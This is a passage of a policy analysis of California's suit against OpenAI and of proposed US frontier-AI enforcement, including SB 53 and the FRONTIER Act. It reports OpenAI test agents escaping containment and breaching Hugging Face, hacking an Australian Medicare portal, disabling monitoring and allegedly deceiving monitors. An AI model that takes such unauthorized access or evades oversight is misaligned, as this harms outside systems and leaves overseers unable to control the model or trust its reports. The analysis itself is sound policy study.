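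Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An internal test earns nothing by itself, so those profits would be hard to calculate, though the state could argue that OpenAI saved money by not building better safeguards.

A court order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably do more for safety than any of these payments. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could make the company improve its monitoring and add other safeguards. But courts grant injunctions to prevent future violations, so OpenAI can argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already fixed the problem. The company has promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

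The state has evidence that the risk continued after July. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In October, it disclosed that agents deployed inside the company could disable monitoring. OpenAI could answer that finding such problems shows its new reviews are working. The judge would need expert help to decide who is right.

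Ho also thought discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. An early settlement could prevent that, unless Bonta insisted on publishing the evidence. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on whether OpenAI violated California law.

### Why the suit doesn't seem to use SB 53

News accounts of the suit mention no claim under SB 53. The penalties Bonta requested also suggest there isn't one, since they match the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, not the much higher maximum under SB 53. He could still use SB 53 indirectly by arguing that violating it is also an unlawful business practice. But he doesn't need SB 53 to make any of the reported allegations, which concern unsafe tests, unauthorized access and misleading statements.

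SB 53's reporting duty was probably little help to him. According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the breach to the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED added that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

This reading may be too broad. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to "deceive monitors about their misbehavior", Broadband Breakfast reports. If that happened during the July test, and the risk was great enough, OpenAI might have had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August, 15 days after it connected the attack to its own agents. Those reports are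 confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

SB 53 also makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, which seems a more promising route. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, for example to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. If those safeguards also applied to models in internal tests, the July breach might be evidence that OpenAI violated the law.

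To win on that theory, Bonta would need to show what OpenAI promised in the framework about internal tests in July and that it broke that promise. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he doesn't have to show either, and he can get an injunction more easily. So the apparent absence of SB 53 from the suit suggests that a law written for frontier AI was less useful to its enforcer than a general consumer-protection statute, but it doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53.

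Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that more work was needed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and made companies take further measures against such incidents. A good auditor might well have asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its agents as its own researchers recommended, though the auditor might not have found the previously unknown flaw that let the agents out.

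A broader reporting duty would probably be manageable. If California had received a report on each of the 80 losses of control and one official had spent two days on each, the work would have taken 160 days, less than a working year.

### OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. NPR reported that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Prosecutors and attorneys general can't sue everyone at once, and it is reasonable to begin with a serious incident that OpenAI has largely admitted.

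The argument could even hurt OpenAI in court. If every lab knew that agents sometimes escape, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that the breach was unforeseeable.

A better objection to relying on lawsuits is that an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to keep using cheaper and weaker test environments. It could also discourage them from disclosing incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED noted that the others' silence didn't mean they had none. On 16 September, OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure how significant they were, according to Reuters. If a company that discloses incidents gets sued while a secretive one doesn't, other developers have a reason to avoid similar policies. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce that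 problem.

### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In response, the state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, Myrow reports. The portal belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

How serious this was depends partly on what the agent saw. A statistics portal might hold only totals, such as the number of claims in each region, or it might also give access to individual records. The California complaint describes the material as non-public data, according to International Business Times UK. Bonta's office has also referred more generally to government databases of sensitive health information. These allegations don't establish that the agent read any patient's file.

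The date OpenAI discovered the intrusion could affect the California case. If the company knew before 11 July, it went on testing similar agents after one of them had broken into a government system, which would make the Hugging Face breach look much more foreseeable. If it found out only during a later review, that would be evidence of poor monitoring. Press accounts of the complaint date the access to June but don't give the date of discovery or of any notice to the Australian government. According to Reuters, AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

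None of the American frontier laws requires a developer to warn a foreign government. Australia's own data-breach law requires the organization that holds personal information to notify the privacy commissioner and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm, but it puts no such duty on the company whose software broke in. An Australian agency that failed to notice the intrusion would therefore have depended on OpenAI to tell it.

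Australia's privacy commissioner can investigate how well a government agency protects its data, and its federal police can investigate hacking, but neither supervises OpenAI's tests in San Francisco. Australian criminal law makes it easier to attribute intent to a company, since prosecutors can rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on such an "internal culture". But Australian prosecutors would also have to show that an employee, agent or officer of the company committed the act, and a court would probably not treat an AI agent as any of these.

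### Which enforcement jobs got done

Public bodies investigated the breach, but the companies and outside researchers did most of the urgent work.

| Job | Who did it after the breach | Result by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving information | Law enforcement and the European Commission heard from OpenAI; the public first heard from Hugging Face | Basic facts public within 10 days |
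| Inspecting OpenAI's test environments | Apparently no public body | None |
| Investigating | METR; California and other states; Hawley; the Federal Trade Commission; the European Commission | Independent report after 46 days; no official findings |
| Deciding whether OpenAI broke the law | Nobody yet | California's suit pending |
| Punishing | Nobody yet | No penalty |
| Ordering a repair or halt | No public body; OpenAI restricted access to the model itself | California and Florida have asked courts for orders |

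Delay was less of a problem for the investigation than the table suggests. Four months is quick for a state to file a complicated lawsuit, and the evidence should still exist if OpenAI obeys the demands to preserve it. The delay mattered more for safety. After 21 July, no public body had clear authority to decide whether OpenAI could safely resume similar tests. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model within hours, but it used export controls, which would be an even stranger tool for an internal test that went wrong. The European Commission can restrict models, but lawyers disagree about whether its powers cover models still in testing.

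An emergency power to halt a model would not have stopped the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely source until a week after it ended, so an official would not have known which company to call in time. To prevent the breach, someone would have had to inspect the test environment and OpenAI's monitoring before the test began.

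## Proposals for who should enforce

No American law yet lets a public body inspect a frontier developer's test environment before something goes wrong. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change that, and the most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, licensed private firms would do most of the inspecting, attorneys general would sue for penalties, and the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model. Other proposals rely on government testers or a single regulator.

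Several of these ideas go back to July 2023, when Markus Anderljung and more than 20 colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that governments needed safety standards, registration and reporting rules to show officials what developers were doing, and a way to make companies comply. The options for compliance included a supervisory authority that could penalize violations and a licensing system that would require companies to get permission to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

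The FRONTIER Act includes registration, reporting and a supervisor, but licenses the inspectors and lets developers release models without permission. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, traces this approach to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wanted the government to set goals and private regulators to compete to meet them.

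The bill's sponsors, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), started with a much larger plan, a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which they released in June 2026. The draft would have written CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

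More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that clause. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors then split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

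### Three tiers of developer

The bill puts developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it, plus some of its own.

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents; publish a report with each new model | None |
| Large | Over the last 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; send regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yearly audit of whether the company followed its framework |
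| Very large | Over the last 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Respond to a verifier's findings | Licensed verifier judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test. A research company that had spent $12 billion and earned $40 million over three years would be in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. King, who supports the bill, calls the double test for very large developers a loophole and would require only one of the two. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers may learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

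### Who would receive reports and inspect

A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would write rules, register large developers, receive incident reports, license verifiers and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 mostly leaves the content of those frameworks to the companies, so minimum requirements would make it harder for a developer to protect itself by writing a vague one.

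The FRONTIER Act lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but a theft of weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the silent theft in the stolen-model example would be reportable. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and perhaps each of its more than 80 losses of control, though the bill doesn't define that phrase. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. State attorneys general, the officials who sue, could opt in to receive the ordinary reports.

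The bill's duty to tell the truth covers specific documents, whereas the state laws cover a developer's statements about catastrophic risk more generally. An inaccuracy in the report that a developer publishes with a new model is a violation only if the developer knew about it. The bill also penalizes false information in a large developer's registration statement, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer sends the Under Secretary after each assessment. Neither penalty expressly depends on what the company knew. A misleading press release wouldn't violate any of these rules. A knowing lie to the Under Secretary could also be a federal crime under the existing law on false statements. The June draft protected employees who report dangers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not.

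The bill would give federal officials no explicit right to enter a developer's offices or test its models. For the largest companies, it would give that access to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, each IVO would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident.

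An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard may be too permissive. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million, and a successful developer could easily claim benefits larger than that. Many people would want more protection against a disaster of that size.

The bill also leaves unclear what happens if a developer ignores the IVO. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the findings, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill penalizes a company for not sending the description, but doesn't clearly require it to fix what the IVO found. The Under Secretary could write rules on when a correction is mandatory, but the penalty clause for this part of the bill doesn't mention those rules.

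The assessments would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Even if the first IVO got its licence that day, the largest developers would have until mid-2028 to hire one, and their duty to do so would never begin if no firm qualified.

### Who would seek penalties

The Under Secretary could not fine anyone. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day would count as a separate violation. The late report in the stolen-model example would arrive 52 days after the federal deadline, so it could cost the developer up to $52 million. Courts could also order the company to comply. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's figure.

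The bill is meant to keep federal and state lawyers from duplicating each other's work. A state would normally notify the US attorney general before suing, and it couldn't sue over violations already covered by a federal suit. If the federal suit came second, the state's would pause, and it could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. States could therefore act when the federal government did not, but a lenient federal settlement might end their case.

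### The power to halt a model

Only the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need their agreement. The order could suspend or restrict a model's release, development or internal use, so it could cover tests like OpenAI's. An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours.

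The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company if there wasn't time. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the company could see all the information behind the order. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence, which helps the company but might discourage the secretary from relying on intelligence.

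A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To extend the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. The final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The penalty for breaking an order could reach $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

No court could review a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse, it seems no court could ever decide whether the facts had justified it. A model that earned $10 million a day would lose $450 million in sales over 45 days offline. A federal trial court in Washington could cancel a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

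The trigger also needs clearer wording. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A secretary could therefore argue that the risk of a disaster ten years away is already present. A court would probably give the word "imminent" some meaning, but the company couldn't be sure of that.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not send another letter like the one about Fable on those grounds. It might still use export law if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign army.

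### What would happen to the state laws

The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. King describes the clause as overriding new state laws, which could leave existing ones in force. The bill doesn't define "new", so courts might have to decide whether the clause covers existing laws.

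The clause in the July text would last indefinitely, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, complained about that limit at a conference on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

If the clause covered existing laws, New York's new office and California's emergency office would lose most of their work on frontier developers. State attorneys general would be in a better position because they could enforce the federal duties and seek higher penalties than SB 53 allows. Laws that apply to every business would remain in force, so California could presumably continue its consumer-protection and public-nuisance suit against OpenAI.

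Companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, called for a consistent national approach at the same conference. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. But that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about three laws that apply to a handful of companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

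### Congress in November and December 2026

Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Neither seems to have happened by early December. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, having won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a stronger bill. It would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, expand independent verification, and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*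 (2026). This last power would close the gap concerning developers that ignore an IVO. The bill would also establish an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

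Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end debate on a bill in the Senate. President Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, and if he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and roughly 30 House Republicans, even with every Democrat in favor. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan interest in several areas but expects divided government to make the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

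More than two dozen House members also formed a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus can't compel a company to answer its questions, so it would depend on developers' cooperation.

### Government review and other alternatives

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some of the rival plans would have officials do the checking themselves. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed a mandatory government review of frontier AI, while the FRONTIER Act would leave such reviews mainly to private verifiers.

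An earlier Senate bill, proposed in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, shows how such a review could work. It would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. A company that released an advanced model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill seems to require only that developers take part in the tests, not that their models pass, so the department could discover a dangerous capability and still lack the power to stop the release.

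Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed her own framework. It could become important because her committee handles much of the Senate's work on technology and she is in line to lead it in January. In 2024 she sponsored a bill to give CAISI's predecessor, the government's testing body, a basis in law and have it develop voluntary standards, without giving it enforcement powers.

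Representative Pramila Jayapal, also a Washington Democrat, would go much further. Her outline of a National AI Charter Act, as described by Broadband Breakfast, would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every 10 years. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. This is close to the licensing that Anderljung and his colleagues discussed in 2023. The charter requirement would give the state a very strong sanction, but a vote in Congress seems a poor way to judge a company's safety, since members could trade approval for jobs in their districts.

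In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Britain now relies mostly on existing regulators, such as those for privacy, communications and medicines. A single body would have less excuse for ignoring a model that hospitals, banks and schools all use. But a regulator that dealt with human rights problems as varied as discrimination, surveillance and catastrophes might spend most of its time on common complaints unless the law reserved staff for frontier models.

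### A new agency or an existing department

Supporters of a separate agency have good reason to distrust the Commerce Department. It promotes American business, and the president can fire its secretary at will. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could decide whether to halt a leading American product, regardless of the Under Secretary's view. The Energy Department has a similar conflict because it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's research and weapons work and uses AI in its own research. An agency with no other mission would at least not have to weigh safety against exports or weapons.

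The main argument for using an existing department is that it could start sooner. Commerce already has lawyers, secure offices, export-control investigators and CAISI's testers. A new agency would have to hire staff and find offices before it could examine any models. Even the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over staff and duties from other regulators, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. Formal independence may also protect an agency less than it appears to, as the dismissal of the Federal Trade Commission's Democratic members in 2025 showed.

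Placing a new office inside Commerce is a reasonable compromise, but the July bill gives that office almost no protection. Without creating a new agency, Congress could give the Under Secretary a fixed term and require the secretary to publish any decision to overrule the Under Secretary's advice.

### Private verifiers or public inspectors

King argues that licensed private firms could attract engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. They could also change their methods as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress. He expects them to compete on quality because no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent and a firm that did poor work would lose its licence.

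Under the bill, developers choose their verifiers, and they may not want strict ones either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks picked and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and would generally have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But revocation would come only after the mistake, and verifiers would have less incentive to please developers if the Under Secretary assigned them, as researchers assigned the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

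The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law protecting makers of emergency vaccines. Without some protection, firms might be unable to get insurance and might refuse the work. But full immunity for careless work seems too generous, and a cap on damages would still give IVOs a reason to be thorough.

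Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53, wants the government to check developers itself at first. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball argue that an independent market for this assurance doesn't exist yet, so the government should provide it and gradually transfer it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. They also want the government to have the final say on safety standards, because they think the three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments.

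This plan requires the government to hire many specialists when it has the fewest, and the European AI Office has found such hiring difficult. The FRONTIER Act doesn't avoid the problem, because officials must be able to evaluate a frontier model themselves to tell whether a verifier did it properly. Using private verifiers requires fewer public experts, perhaps far fewer, but the government must have them before the first licence.

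### The testing centre and the new office's budget

The June draft gave CAISI a place in the verification system and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, according to King. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI or authorize any money for the new office. Developers would pay fees, but these would cover only the cost of registration, not the cost of licensing verifiers or reading incident reports.

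The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act provides for the Under Secretary's office in only one line of its definitions, although the official would have to write several sets of rules and build the reporting channels within 180 days. A federal office that hired as slowly as New York's would probably miss its deadlines, and late licensing rules would delay every IVO.

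Congress often creates a duty in one bill and pays for it in another, so the omission won't necessarily make the proposal fail. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at the Commerce Department within 60 days (House Science Committee, 2026). The two bills could work together, but Congress might pass one without the other.

King supports keeping CAISI out of enforcement. He thinks it should supply testing methods that everyone respects while other officials handle licences and penalties, and that Congress should invest heavily in it. The separation would preserve the candour that voluntary testing encourages. Supporters of a merger can answer that developers can refuse voluntary tests, and that an official who must decide within hours whether to halt a model needs staff who already know it.

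The FRONTIER Act only weakly connects testing to enforcement. If the department has published assessment methods, the secretary must have a technical assessment that uses them before issuing a final emergency order. A department that has published no methods could therefore halt a model without testing it. Congress could fix this by assigning CAISI to write the methods and carry out the assessment.

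### Which body would handle each duty

The table compares the July bill, the reported changes in Trahan's November outline, the 2025 Energy Department bill and ARI's minimum conditions. "Silent" means a proposal does not assign the duty to anyone. Gottheimer's government reviewers would belong in the row on outside checks, and a British single regulator would presumably handle the duties in every row.

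| Duty | FRONTIER Act, July text | November outline, reported changes | Energy Department bill | ARI's conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements; federal or opted-in state attorney general sues | Federal officials could order corrections | Silent | One or more federal agencies set standards and impose penalties |
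| Report incidents | Under Secretary receives reports; opted-in state attorneys general get them too and can sue | More incidents reportable | Silent | Silent |
| Tell the truth | Federal or opted-in state attorney general sues over knowing falsehoods in model reports, false registration statements and misleading post-assessment reports | None reported | Silent | Evaluation results must be public; silent on who punishes a lie |
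| Allow outside checks | Private auditor for large developers; licensed IVO for very large ones | More independent verification; audits of AI systems that build AI | Energy Department tests models itself | Government first, approved private firms later |
| Secure or halt a model | Auditor or IVO checks security; commerce secretary can halt | Federal officials could order security fixes if safeguards were inadequate | No release without taking part in tests; silent on security | A defined procedure to restrict or pause a model; silent on which body decides |
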